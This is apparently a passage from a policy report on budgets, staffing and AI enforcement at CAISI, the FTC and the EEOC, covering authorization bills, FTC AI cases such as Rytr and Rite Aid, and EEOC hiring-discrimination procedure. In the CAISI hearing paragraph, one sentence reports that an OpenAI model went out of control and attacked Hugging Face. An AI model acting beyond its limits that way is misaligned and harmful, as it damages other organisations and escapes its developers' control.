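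IFP has an interest in a high total because it wrote its paper to persuade Congress and the administration to give CAISI more money. It also signed an April 2026 letter to the House, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), in support of more funding for NIST and CAISI. But the paper's assumptions are public, so readers can change them. The total depends most on the list of tasks. Someone who thinks CAISI should only test advanced models for a few severe risks would leave out much of the work on international standards and industry coordination and get a much lower total.

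The cost may also change from year to year. IFP says that many of CAISI's first tests could run for years before needing major updates. It expects the staff who built them to move on to other work, but Congress could choose to fund a smaller staff instead. Costs could also be higher than estimated, because IFP says that research into hidden backdoors in models could require many more staff than it allowed for. The estimate also uses a single salary for everyone, which understates the pay of senior researchers, whom CAISI has to recruit in competition with AI companies.

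Two comparisons suggest that $10 million is small for the job. The president's request of $27 million is close to IFP's limited version, and the administration has no obvious reason to exaggerate CAISI's needs. The UK's institute has about eight times CAISI's annual allocation, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, carried by ABC News, 2026). Neither comparison shows that the right figure is $84 million. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its total budget to AI evaluation as the UK does. That figure is a weak guide to need, because testing a model does not cost more in a country with a larger government.

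IFP suggests ways to raise the money without waiting for Congress. NIST could move funds within its research account, about 70% of which IFP considers flexible, or the Commerce Department could use a separate fund for one-time expenses. The first option would leave less for NIST's other research and would have to follow the appropriations committees' rules on moving money.

### The authorization bills

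CAISI exists by decision of the Commerce Department, so several members of Congress want to write it into law. In June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to do so, H.R. 9363, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 through FY2032 and change the name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*).

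Obernolte called his own bill's figure insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher amount but did not want it to endanger the bill. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the $100 million.

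Obernolte repeated the figure at a hearing in July, a day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI would benefit from more resources but did not endorse a sum. He stressed that it is difficult to recruit people who could earn far more in industry.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also included a section on CAISI in their *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated June 2. The draft would establish CAISI in law, add safety provisions for advanced models, and ban many state AI laws. The ban makes it more contentious than H.R. 9363, because a member who wants a larger CAISI may still object to overriding the states.

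None of these bills would appropriate any money for CAISI. H.R. 9363 would only authorize $20 million a year, although FedScoop's July report says it "provides" that amount. The CJS subcommittees could still give CAISI $10 million, or nothing, and would have to fit any increase under their existing ceiling. The bill could help CAISI by establishing it in law, which would make it harder for a future Commerce secretary to close, and by giving its supporters an authorized figure to cite when the subcommittees write their bills.

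### CAISI's position in late 2026

CAISI was losing leaders while Congress discussed a larger budget. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The halt makes CAISI's output hard for outsiders to judge. It is also hard to reconcile with the FY2027 request, which uses the number of published reports to measure what the extra $16 million would buy.

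In September, President Trump asked leading AI companies to join a voluntary safety pact, the White House accord, and described their part as "tremendous self-policing." As of early November, the administration had not said how it would check that the companies kept their promises. CAISI would be an obvious choice to do the checking, but its $10 million allocation had not changed.

By October the unit was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes Trump's preferred term for AI. It still had a role in the administration's framework for testing advanced systems before release, but the White House was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)).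 A White House official cited problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings inconvenient for AI companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the unit more influence and possibly more money. Its appropriation still goes to NIST, and any increase for FY2027 depends on the CJS bill.

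## The FTC's money, staff and AI cases

CAISI's funding is one line in a larger NIST account, while the FTC has its own appropriation, most of which is covered by merger filing fees. The FTC's budget fell by about a tenth in FY2026, after roughly 250 employees left in one year. The agency still brings AI cases, mostly against companies that made false claims about AI products and rarely against companies whose AI harmed people.

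### How merger fees pay for the FTC

Companies pay a filing fee, based on the size of the deal, when they notify the government of a large merger under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. The FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division each receive half of the fee. Telemarketers pay for the Do Not Call registry based on how many area codes they download.

The FTC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* requests $426.7 million. Merger fees would supply $286.3 million and Do Not Call fees $18 million, which together make up 71% of the total. The Treasury's General Fund would provide the other $122.4 million.

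The fee figures are estimates, since nobody knows a year ahead how many companies will merge. If fewer merge than expected, taxpayers cover more of the same total through the General Fund. In the proposed appropriation, the General Fund's final share is estimated at "no more than" $122.4 million, so it is less certain who would cover a very large shortfall.

Falling fees also matter when Congress sets the next year's budget. In its FY2027 request, the FTC expected merger fees to be $24.3 million below its baseline. It asked for $25.3 million more from the General Fund, which would raise its total by only $1 million. If Congress refuses to make up the difference, the agency shrinks.

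Higher fees don't automatically give the FTC more to spend, because Congress limits how much of them it may use each year. In FY2025 the FTC collected about $300 million in fees but could not spend $8 million of it. The surplus was much larger after the merger boom of the early 2020s. The FTC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) counts $172 million in fees from earlier years toward its FY2023 budget. For FY2026, the administration expected total fees to rise by $31 million but proposed cutting the FTC's budget by $42.1 million, which would reduce the General Fund's share by $73.1 million.

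Merger fees also help pay for consumer protection. According to the FTC's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report*, competition work cost $218 million that year, while merger fees brought in $282 million. Consumer protection cost $235 million and brought in $18 million. The FTC funds both from the same account, so a merger boom can reduce the tax money needed for a case about deceptive AI advertising.

Money the FTC wins in its cases does not add to its budget. In a September 2025 settlement, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty, which goes to the Treasury, and $1.5 billion in refunds to its customers.

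### Budgets and staff, FY2023 to FY2027

| Fiscal year | Request | Enacted | Staff requested | Staff employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $490 million | $430 million | 1,440 FTE | About 1,230 employees in early 2023 |
| 2024 | $590 million | $425.7 million | 1,690 FTE | 1,349 employees |
| 2025 | $535 million | $425.7 million | 55 more employees | 1,224 FTE |
| 2026 | $383.6 million | $383.6 million | 1,100 FTE | Not yet in a budget document |
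| 2027 | $426.7 million | No final appropriation by early December 2026 | 1,183 FTE | |

The FY2023 figures come from Kelley Drye's *Reading the Tea Leaves in the FTC's 2024 Congressional Budget Request* and Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Makes Case for Increased Enforcement*. The staff numbers mix headcounts with full-time equivalents, so small differences between years mean little.

The FTC's appropriation rose by nearly 40% between FY2020 and FY2023, and the agency used the money to hire about 175 people. For FY2024, Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025, asked Congress to fund another 310 jobs, including 106 in the Bureau of Competition and 62 in the Bureau of Consumer Protection. Congress cut the budget by 1% instead. Federal employees received a 5.2% pay raise at about the same time, and the FTC got no extra money to cover it.

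The next request, for $535 million, was smaller, but Steidler, in *The FTC's FY 2025 Budget Request*, still called it "audacious" for an agency with controversial policies and widespread morale problems. House Republicans proposed a budget $37 million below the previous year's (Frazier, 2024, *A Compromise to Fund the Federal Trade Commission's Office of Technology*). In the end the FTC's budget stayed flat.

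Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump appointed as chairman in January 2025, set out to shrink the FTC. He told a House subcommittee that the agency had about 1,315 employees at the start of FY2025 and 1,221 by May (Ferguson, *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission*, 2025). He wanted about 1,100, a level he said "we can actually afford given our current appropriation," according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Says He Wants to Reduce Agency Staffing Levels by 15%* (2025).

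The reporter Jody Godoy wrote at the time that Ferguson blamed Khan for hiring more people than the agency could pay for. The FTC's inspector general puts more weight on the 1% cut and the unfunded raise. Both can be true, because a workforce that the FTC could afford in FY2023 cost more a year later. But budget pressure from Congress doesn't explain the whole reduction. Ferguson told the subcommittee that he supported the president's promise to shrink the government, and two weeks later the FTC itself requested a smaller budget for FY2026.

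About 250 employees left during FY2025, nearly twice the usual number. Most of the reduction came from buyouts and early retirement rather than layoffs. The FTC had started the year with 1,315 employees, so these departures left about 1,065, plus anyone hired during the year. It had therefore probably come close to its target of 1,100 by September 2025. If it did reach the target, its staff had shrunk by 18% since 2024. The FTE figure of 1,224 reflects only part of this fall because it is a yearly average. The FTC has since begun to hire slowly, favoring paralegals, who cost less than attorneys.

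The FTC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2026* asked for $383.6 million, and Congress enacted that amount, so the 10% cut was the administration's proposal. For FY2027 the administration requested $426.7 million. The FTC describes this as an increase of $1 million because it uses FY2025 as the baseline. Compared with the amount enacted for FY2026, the increase is $43.1 million, or 11%.

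The FTC's appropriation does not expire at the end of the year, and the agency entered FY2026 with $62 million that it had not yet committed. That money could cover the $42.1 million cut for one year but not for two.

### Consumer protection and competition

Nearly all of the FTC's AI cases fall under consumer protection, which had $213.2 million and 583 FTE in the FY2025 budget. Competition had $212.5 million and 600 FTE. The FY2026 request proposed cuts to both, with slightly deeper cuts to competition. Consumer protection would have $194.6 million and 551 FTE, down from a planned 675 FTE in FY2023.

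The FTC requested $213.7 million for consumer protection in FY2027. Of that, $87 million is for support, which leaves $126.7 million and 438 FTE for direct work. Three groups are especially relevant to AI. Privacy and identity protection would have 71 FTE and $17.9 million, marketing practices 75 FTE and $18.9 million, and advertising practices 69 FTE and $17.3 million. Another 38 FTE would handle litigation technology and analysis. All of these employees also work on cases that have nothing to do with AI, such as telemarketing fraud and data breaches.

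The FTC's competition side has also done some AI work, but little of it has led to AI cases. Under Khan, the agency studied partnerships between AI developers and large cloud companies. It also joined the Justice Department to tell a court that hotels cannot use an algorithm to get around price-fixing laws.

Lawsuits also require outside experts, who cost the FTC $15 million in FY2025. In its FY2025 budget request, the agency said that defendants' attorneys and experts can outnumber its own by ten to one in antitrust cases, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Federal Understaffing Spotlight* (2025). A large AI company can also spend heavily on a consumer protection case.

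### The Office of Technology

The FTC created its Office of Technology in February 2023 to bring in-house the experts its lawyers need to tell whether an AI product works. Stephanie Nguyen, the office's first head, said technology was changing too fast for the agency to keep relying on a case-by-case approach and that it needed "to staff up" (Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*).

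The office hired software and privacy engineers, data scientists, researchers who study how people use products, and investigative journalists. When the FTC announced the office, it said these staff would help lawyers decide how to investigate a case, would analyze the data and documents that a company hands over, and would help design the remedy.

Suppose a company advertises software that detects AI-written text with 98% accuracy. A technologist can tell the lawyers to demand the test results, the data behind them and details of the model's training, then check whether the test resembled how customers use the product. A detector might score well on the academic papers it was trained on and badly on ordinary web pages. If the claim is false, the technologist can help write an order that specifies what evidence the company needs before it advertises an accuracy figure again.

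Other remedies are more technical. When the FTC orders a company to delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data, someone has to identify those algorithms and check whether the company has deleted them.

The size of the FTC's Office of Technology is hard to establish. The FY2024 request, sent a month after the office opened, divides the 310 proposed jobs among the FTC's bureaus and offices but has no entry for the Office of Technology. In its FY2025 request, the FTC sought more staff for the office, including software engineers, designers and product managers, citing the rapid development of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Office of Technology* profile says that request did not include a full budget for the office.

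The FY2025 request also sought 10 positions elsewhere in the agency for increasingly complex privacy issues and the rise of AI in advertising, out of 55 proposed new positions in total, according to IAPP's *FTC outlines enforcement needs in FY25 budget request* (2024). Congress kept the budget flat, so the FTC received no new money for the new positions.

The FTC's FY2027 budget does not give a current staff count for the Office of Technology either. It describes the office as one of several that support the bureaus, and its tables combine all support work into 294 FTE. Nguyen has left, and the FTC's *Bureau Directors* page lists Ian Mason as acting chief technology officer.

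Frazier proposed in 2024 that the FTC use the office almost entirely for studies under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. Frazier thought many Republicans objected to the new rules the FTC wrote with the office's expertise, and would accept a larger office if the FTC stopped writing them. Ferguson moved the FTC away from rulemaking, but its budget still fell.

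The Technology Modernization Fund awarded the FTC $14.6 million, outside the agency's normal appropriation, for a data analysis system. The fund also gave NIST $10 million for AI testing. The FTC's FY2026 request included another $3.2 million for storing and analyzing large datasets, because the data in its cases was growing by 15% a year. Both investments could help with AI cases, but neither is only for AI.

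### AI cases by type

The FTC's clearest case about harm from an AI system was against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition to identify people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system wrongly flagged customers, including children, and that most of those affected were people of color. In December 2023 the agency announced an order banning the company for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, but it paid no fine.

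The FTC treated Rite Aid's use of the system as unfair because the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent harm, such as testing the system's accuracy. The case did not depend on anything Rite Aid had promised its customers. It is the closest the FTC has come to the kind of enforcement the 2023 joint statement described.

False claims about AI products are more common. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but it was 53% accurate in independent testing. The FTC's 2025 order requires the company to stop making misleading claims and to notify customers. Evolv sold AI-based security scanners to schools and allegedly exaggerated how well they could find weapons and ignore harmless objects. Some schools gained the right to cancel their contracts. IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias, allegedly without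 enough evidence. accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website accessible to people with disabilities.

The FTC announced five cases on September 25, 2024, under the name Operation AI Comply:

- DoNotPay sold what it called a "robot lawyer" but had not tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. It agreed to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers.
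- Ascend Ecom promised that AI tools would help customers earn thousands of dollars a month from online stores. The settlement includes a $25 million judgment, part of which the FTC suspended because the defendants could not pay.
- Ecommerce Empire Builders sold training and online stores with similar promises about AI.
- FBA Machine also sold supposedly AI-powered online stores. The FTC alleged that customers lost more than $15.9 million.
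- Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews.

In January 2025, the FTC published a summary of its technology work that lists eight companies under the operation. The summary adds Evolv and IntelliVision, whose cases came later, and Automators AI, an online-store business that the FTC had sued in 2023.

The sums vary so much partly because of a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The Court ruled that the FTC cannot use Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to recover money for consumers, as it had done for decades. The FTC now relies more on another section, which lets it seek money in federal court if a company has broken a specific FTC rule. One such rule covers the sale of business opportunities, so the FTC can seek tens of millions from a company like Ascend Ecom. A company that exaggerates the accuracy of its software may have broken only the general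 ban on deception, and the FTC often settles such cases in return for a promise to stop.

A large judgment is poor evidence of a case's importance for AI. In the online-store cases, AI was mostly a new selling point for a familiar kind of fraud. The Rite Aid order brought in no money but restricted how a large company could use an AI system on the public.

### The Rytr order

Rytr was the most disputed of the five cases from September 2024. The company's writing assistant could draft emails, blog posts and many other kinds of text, and one feature generated reviews and testimonials. A subscriber could enter a few words about a product and receive a review with details the subscriber had never supplied. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had produced hundreds of reviews, and a few had produced tens of thousands.

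The FTC argued that Rytr had given others the means to deceive, and that offering its review-generating feature was itself unfair because the feature was likely to cause substantial harm and had little or no legitimate use. The agency did not accuse Rytr of posting fake reviews or lying to its customers. The order, which became final in December 2024, barred Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews but required no payment.

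The three Democratic commissioners voted for the case and the two Republicans, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted against it. The commissioners were unanimous in the other four cases. Commissioners from both parties agreed that the FTC should pursue false claims about AI but disagreed about whether a toolmaker is responsible for what its customers might do.

Supporters of the order argued that fake reviews mislead shoppers and hurt honest businesses, and that the FTC cannot find everyone who posts them. Removing a tool that writes them by the thousand could therefore prevent more harm than suing its users one at a time. It is also hard to imagine why an honest customer would need tens of thousands of reviews, or a review with invented details.

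Ferguson and Holyoak objected that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted a false review written with Rytr. A person could use the feature to draft an honest review and correct the details before posting it. They also thought the FTC's theory was too broad, since people can use almost any general-purpose writing tool for fraud. If possible misuse is enough to make a tool illegal, developers may avoid building useful ones.

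The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the FTC a reason to return to the case. It instructed the agency to review investigations begun under President Biden for theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation." It also directed the FTC to review its final orders and court judgments, and to seek to change or set aside any that had this effect.

On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside the Rytr order. By then Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were the only commissioners left. The agency concluded that the original complaint had not met the requirements of the FTC Act and that the order burdened AI innovation. Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that condemning a technology because someone could misuse it was inconsistent with the law.

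The lack of evidence about actual fake reviews was a weakness in the FTC's case against Rytr. The heavy users make it likely that some customers were using the tool for deception, but the order took the feature away from everyone. Still, Rytr had agreed to the order, which left the rest of its product alone, so the burden on innovation was small. The reversal matters more as a signal to other developers that the FTC's current leadership is unlikely to act against an AI tool that makes fraud easier unless it has stronger evidence that the developer knew about the fraud or caused it.

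Even with the order set aside, a rule the FTC finalized in 2024 bans businesses from creating, buying or selling fake reviews, whether a person or an AI system wrote them.

### AI cases per year

The count of AI cases below includes a company if the FTC publicly accused it of harmful use of AI, false claims about an AI product or service, or providing an AI tool for deception. Each company, or group of connected companies, counts once, in the calendar year when the FTC first filed or announced its complaint. The count leaves out studies, policy statements, and privacy cases in which AI appears only in the remedy. It also leaves out companies that merely have "AI" in their names, such as Cleo AI, which paid $17 million over cash advances.

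| Year | AI cases | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | Automators AI, Rite Aid |
| 2024 | 8 | FBA Machine, NGL Labs, DoNotPay, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, Rytr, Evolv, IntelliVision |
| 2025 | 4 | accessiBe, Click Profit, Workado, Air AI |
| 2026, to early December | At least 1 | Cox Media Group |

These figures are minimums, especially for 2026, because the FTC may mention AI in a complaint but not in the announcement. A looser rule would add the privacy cases against Amazon and Ring, in which the FTC ordered the deletion of algorithms. A stricter rule would drop the case against NGL Labs, whose anonymous messaging app allegedly harmed teenagers in several ways, because the company's claim that AI filtered out bullying was only one part of that case.

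Khan's FTC brought the accessiBe case in January 2025, and Ferguson's FTC brought the other three cases that year. All three concern alleged false claims. Click Profit and Air AI both sold business opportunities, as most of the Operation AI Comply companies did. AI enforcement therefore continued after the change in leadership, but the FTC has brought no known case like the Rite Aid one since.

### Inquiries and new duties since 2025

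Ferguson has said that the FTC should apply existing laws to AI in a "circumspect and appropriate" way, and he has not indicated plans for new AI rules (*Privacy, AI, and Consumer Protection Takeaways from FTC Chairman's House Testimony*). His main exception is protecting children.

In September 2025 the FTC opened a Section 6(b) study of AI chatbots that act as companions. It ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to provide information on how they test for harm to children and teenagers, make money from users' engagement, and enforce their age limits. The study can lead to a public report or later investigations, but it is not an accusation that any of the companies broke the law.

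The FTC had already referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department in January 2025, in the last days of Khan's tenure, about alleged risks to young users of Snap's chatbot, My AI. Ferguson opposed the referral. The FTC did not publish the complaint, so the count above excludes it.

In August 2026 the FTC issued orders worth $930,000 in another false advertising case, this one involving Cox Media Group. The company had marketed a service called Active Listening as using AI to target advertisements based on conversations near people's phones and other devices. As in the robot lawyer case, the FTC objected to a claim about what the technology could do.

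In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on companies that secretly distort their AI systems' answers for ideological reasons, a newer focus for the agency. The proposal followed a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the FTC to explain how its ban on deception applies to AI models and when that ban overrides state laws requiring changes to truthful outputs. The statement would not create a new offense, so the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case. Investigating how a company shaped its model's answers would also take technical expertise that the Office of Technology was supposed to provide.

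The Take It Down Act also requires the FTC to enforce rules on intimate images posted without consent. Since May 19, 2026, websites and apps covered by the act must let people report these images and remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC can investigate and sue those that don't, and seek civil penalties. According to the FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), its staff built a dedicated website for complaints and were looking for people with the right skills to support enforcement.

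The work is expensive because complaints may include illegal or highly sensitive images, which the FTC has to store securely. The agency estimated that the first year would cost $10 million, made up of $6 million for computer systems and $4 million for 19 full-time-equivalent staff. Its $383.6 million budget request for FY2026 included this amount. Spending the full $10 million would leave $373.6 million for everything else, 12% less than the FTC's total budget the year before.

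## The EEOC's money, staff and AI work

Most of the FTC's AI cases depend on what a company told its customers. An EEOC case about hiring software would usually depend on statistics about who applied, whom the software rejected, and whether the gap between groups is too large to be chance. The EEOC had $455 million in FY2025, slightly more than the FTC, but it also receives about 88,000 discrimination complaints a year. It has settled one lawsuit over automated hiring, and in 2025 it abandoned the legal theory that best fits most AI tools.

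### Budgets and staff, FY2023 to FY2027

| Fiscal year | Funding | Staff (FTE) | Charges received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $455 million | 2,143 | 81,055 |
| 2024 | $455 million | 2,247 | 88,531 |
| 2025 | $455 million | 2,027 | 88,201 |
| 2026 | $435.4 million | 1,803 (estimate) | 88,201 (estimate) |
| 2027 (request) | $455.5 million | 1,850 | 88,201 (estimate) |

A charge is a formal complaint of discrimination against an employer. Most of these figures come from the EEOC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, and the older staff numbers come from its *Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025).

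Congress gave the EEOC the same amount three years in a row while the agency's pay and benefits rose from $325.6 million to $341.6 million, which left less for everything else. The EEOC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) sets out the administration's proposal to cut the agency's funding by $19.6 million, or 4%. Congress enacted exactly the amount requested, as it did for the FTC. The FY2027 request would restore the money but only 47 of the 224 full-time equivalents that the EEOC expected to lose in FY2026.

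Some sources give a much lower staff figure for FY2025 than the yearly average of 2,027 FTE. AFGE's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*, a paper by the union that represents the agency's employees, puts it at 1,814 FTE at the end of the year. The Deferred Resignation Program probably explains the difference. It let federal employees who agreed to resign stop working but stay on the payroll until September 30, 2025. Someone who left in the spring under this program still counted toward the yearly average, while the 1,814 figure appears to cover only the people who remained. A note in the EEOC's financial report links the fall in FTE to employees in the program, but neither the report nor the AFGE paper reconciles the two numbers.

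The lower figure better reflects what the agency could do in FY2026. The EEOC's inspector general counted about 2,170 employees at the start of FY2025 and reported that the agency expected fewer than 1,700 in FY2026. AFGE puts the drop from FY2024 at 25%, but by its own numbers the drop is 19%.

The EEOC lost about 100 investigators in FY2025 and had roughly 450 left across 53 offices, according to the union AFGE. That works out to nearly 200 new charges per investigator for the year. AFGE wants Congress to fund more staff, so it has a reason to emphasize the strain, but the inspector general also warned that the losses would probably reduce the agency's output.

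The EEOC expects to resolve more charges each year, from 90,743 in FY2025 to 93,468 in FY2026 and 100,005 in FY2027. New technology may help, but the totals are a poor measure of how thoroughly the agency investigates, because a resolution can be a large settlement or a file closed without finding anything. AFGE argues that the EEOC relied on "perfunctory case closures" in earlier periods of tight budgets.

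### How an AI hiring case would proceed

Suppose a woman applies for a warehouse job and software rejects her. She usually has 180 days to file a charge with the EEOC, or 300 days if a state or local agency enforces a similar law. But she may not know that software made the decision, and she can't see how it treated other women.

A commissioner can also file a charge without waiting for an applicant to complain. Andrea Lucas, who now chairs the EEOC, did this as a commissioner in a case about antisemitic harassment at Columbia University, which settled for $21 million. A commissioner's charge would suit an AI case in which the agency heard about a suspicious tool from a researcher or a former employee.

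The EEOC notifies the employer and may offer mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides reach an agreement. Mediation settled 7,929 charges in FY2025. It can get one applicant a job or money, but it's unlikely to reveal whether the software rejects women in general.

If the charge goes to an investigator, the next step is to request a record of every applicant, the score the software gave each one, the cutoff, and the employer's evidence that high scorers do the job better. A vendor may hold some of this and regard it as a trade secret. The model may also have changed since the woman applied, so the investigator has to find out which version rejected her.

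The EEOC can subpoena an employer that refuses to provide information, and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. It filed 13 of these enforcement actions in FY2025. In December 2025 a court ordered Vallarta, a supermarket chain with more than 80 locations, to produce data for an investigation into whether it had excluded non-Hispanic people from jobs. The EEOC could use the same power to obtain the records of a hiring algorithm.

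Analysts then compare how the software treated different groups. If the EEOC finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer discriminated, it must try conciliation, a confidential negotiation over money and changes to the employer's practices. It can sue only if conciliation fails, and the commissioners must vote on large or unusual cases. If the agency decides not to sue, it gives the applicant a notice of her right to sue.

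The EEOC often resolves large cases without going to court. In FY2025 its systemic program, which handles charges that may affect a whole company or industry, resolved 444 investigations and obtained more than $55 million for 1,823 workers. The agency filed only six systemic lawsuits that year. Counting lawsuits therefore leaves out most of the EEOC's work, although employers have less reason to settle if they don't expect the agency to sue.

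### Why the four-fifths rule needs statisticians

Anyone can check whether one group's selection rate is at least four-fifths (80%) of another's, but the result can mislead. The table shows three employers whose software screens equal numbers of men and women.

| Applicants | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's rate as a share of men's | Size of the gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
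| 10 men, 10 women | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.9 |
| 100 men, 100 women | 50 | 30 | 60% | 2.9 |
| 5,000 men, 5,000 women | 2,500 | 2,250 | 90% | 5.0 |

The employer with 20 applicants fails the four-fifths test, but the gap in selection rates is weak evidence of bias. If its software had picked eight of the 20 people at random, three or fewer would have been women about one time in three.

With 200 applicants the pass rates stay the same, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. To measure this, the last column shows the gap divided by the variation that chance alone would usually produce. Courts often look for a result of at least two or three.

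The employer with 10,000 applicants meets the four-fifths test because women passed the screen at 90% of the men's rate, above the 80% threshold. But a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a million times. The software passed 250 fewer women than men, which is more than the number of people who applied to the other two employers combined. Hiring software makes such cases more common because one tool can screen applicants for many employers.

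Combining applicants for different jobs can make hiring software look discriminatory even when it passes men and women at the same rate for each job. For example, 80 men and 20 women might apply to be drivers, with the software passing 60% of each group, while 20 men and 80 women apply for office work, with the software passing 20% of each. If an investigator combines the jobs, 52 of the 100 men pass but only 28 of the 100 women, which looks like severe discrimination.

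Combined figures can also hide a disparity in one job. Someone has to decide which applicants to compare, which of them met the basic requirements, and whether experience or another legitimate factor explains the disparity. The employer will hire its own experts to dispute each choice. A different kind of specialist, usually an industrial psychologist, then has to judge whether the scores predict job performance.

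### AI work from 2021 to 2024

In October 2021, Charlotte Burrows, then the EEOC's chair, started the Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Fairness Initiative. The agency planned to hold listening sessions, gather information about how employers used hiring technology, and explain how existing law applied to it.

The initiative led to two main guidance documents. The one from May 2022, on the Americans with Disabilities Act, warned, for example, that software analyzing speech in recorded interviews might give a low score to someone with a speech impediment who could do the job well. Employers might have to offer such an applicant another way to complete the assessment.

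In its May 2023 document on Title VII, the EEOC encouraged employers to check their tools for adverse impact, intended or not, and explained that they could be responsible for tools that vendors had designed. It also cautioned that the four-fifths rule was only a rule of thumb. In December 2024 the EEOC added a fact sheet on wearable technology in the workplace.

The EEOC made technology-related discrimination an enforcement priority in September 2023. Its strategic enforcement plan for FY2024 to FY2028 listed the subject as an emerging issue, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). According to Seyfarth, the agency intended under the plan to investigate whether automated systems harmed protected groups when employers used them to target job advertisements, recruit workers or help make hiring decisions.

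The priority came with no funding. The EEOC's budget tables divide enforcement into investigation, mediation, litigation and similar categories, with no line for employers' use of AI. The AI spending the agency describes is for its own operations. It is testing Microsoft's Copilot, trying out AI for legal research and witness transcripts, and considering chatbots to answer public inquiries. These tools may save staff time, but they don't examine employers' hiring software.

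The EEOC has settled one lawsuit over automated hiring, which it filed in May 2022 against iTutorGroup, a company that hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. One rejected applicant reapplied with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical information, and was offered an interview. In 2023 the company denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $365,000 to more than 200 rejected applicants, an average of less than $1,825 each.

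The alleged rule in this case, which many articles describe as the EEOC's first AI discrimination case, was a fixed age limit that a clerk could have applied by hand. The EEOC accused the company of deliberate discrimination, so it didn't need to explain how a complex model had learned a pattern or show that a neutral-looking score had an unjustified effect. The settlement confirmed that automating an unlawful rule doesn't make it lawful, but it did little to test how the law applies to opaque models.

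### The end of disparate-impact enforcement

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted by Seyfarth). The order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. On May 20, Lucas announced that the EEOC would not investigate or sue over neutral practices because of their unequal outcomes.

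On September 15, 2025, the EEOC told its field offices in a memo to close the remaining disparate-impact investigations by the end of the month. Seyfarth reports that the agency then closed charges that rested only on disparate impact and sent the workers notices of their right to sue.

A worker with such a notice can still go to court, but without the EEOC's investigators or its power to demand records before a lawsuit begins. Seyfarth is unsure whether private lawyers will take over, since they have avoided large hiring cases because of the cost and the difficulty of identifying the people an employer wrongly turned away. Software that rejects applicants without telling them why makes those people even harder to identify.

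A former Amazon delivery driver challenged the closures on October 20, 2025, in *Cross v. EEOC*. She says that strict delivery quotas left drivers without bathroom breaks and that this disadvantaged women in particular. The EEOC closed her charge under the memo. She argues that the closure policy is arbitrary and that the law requires the agency to investigate charges like hers. The case isn't about hiring software, but a ruling in her favor could require the EEOC to investigate AI charges that it now closes. Seyfarth thought it unlikely that one worker's lawsuit would change the agency's priorities.

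The EEOC has also given up some of its ability to analyze data. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Plans Office Reorganization in Latest Trump-Era Shift* (2025) reports that the agency cut the jobs of many statisticians and labor economists, removed its AI guidance from its website, and told Congress in September 2025 that it would dissolve its main data and analytics office and move the work elsewhere in the agency. The National Partnership for Women & Families (2025), an advocacy group that opposes the change, points out that this office supported systemic lawsuits.

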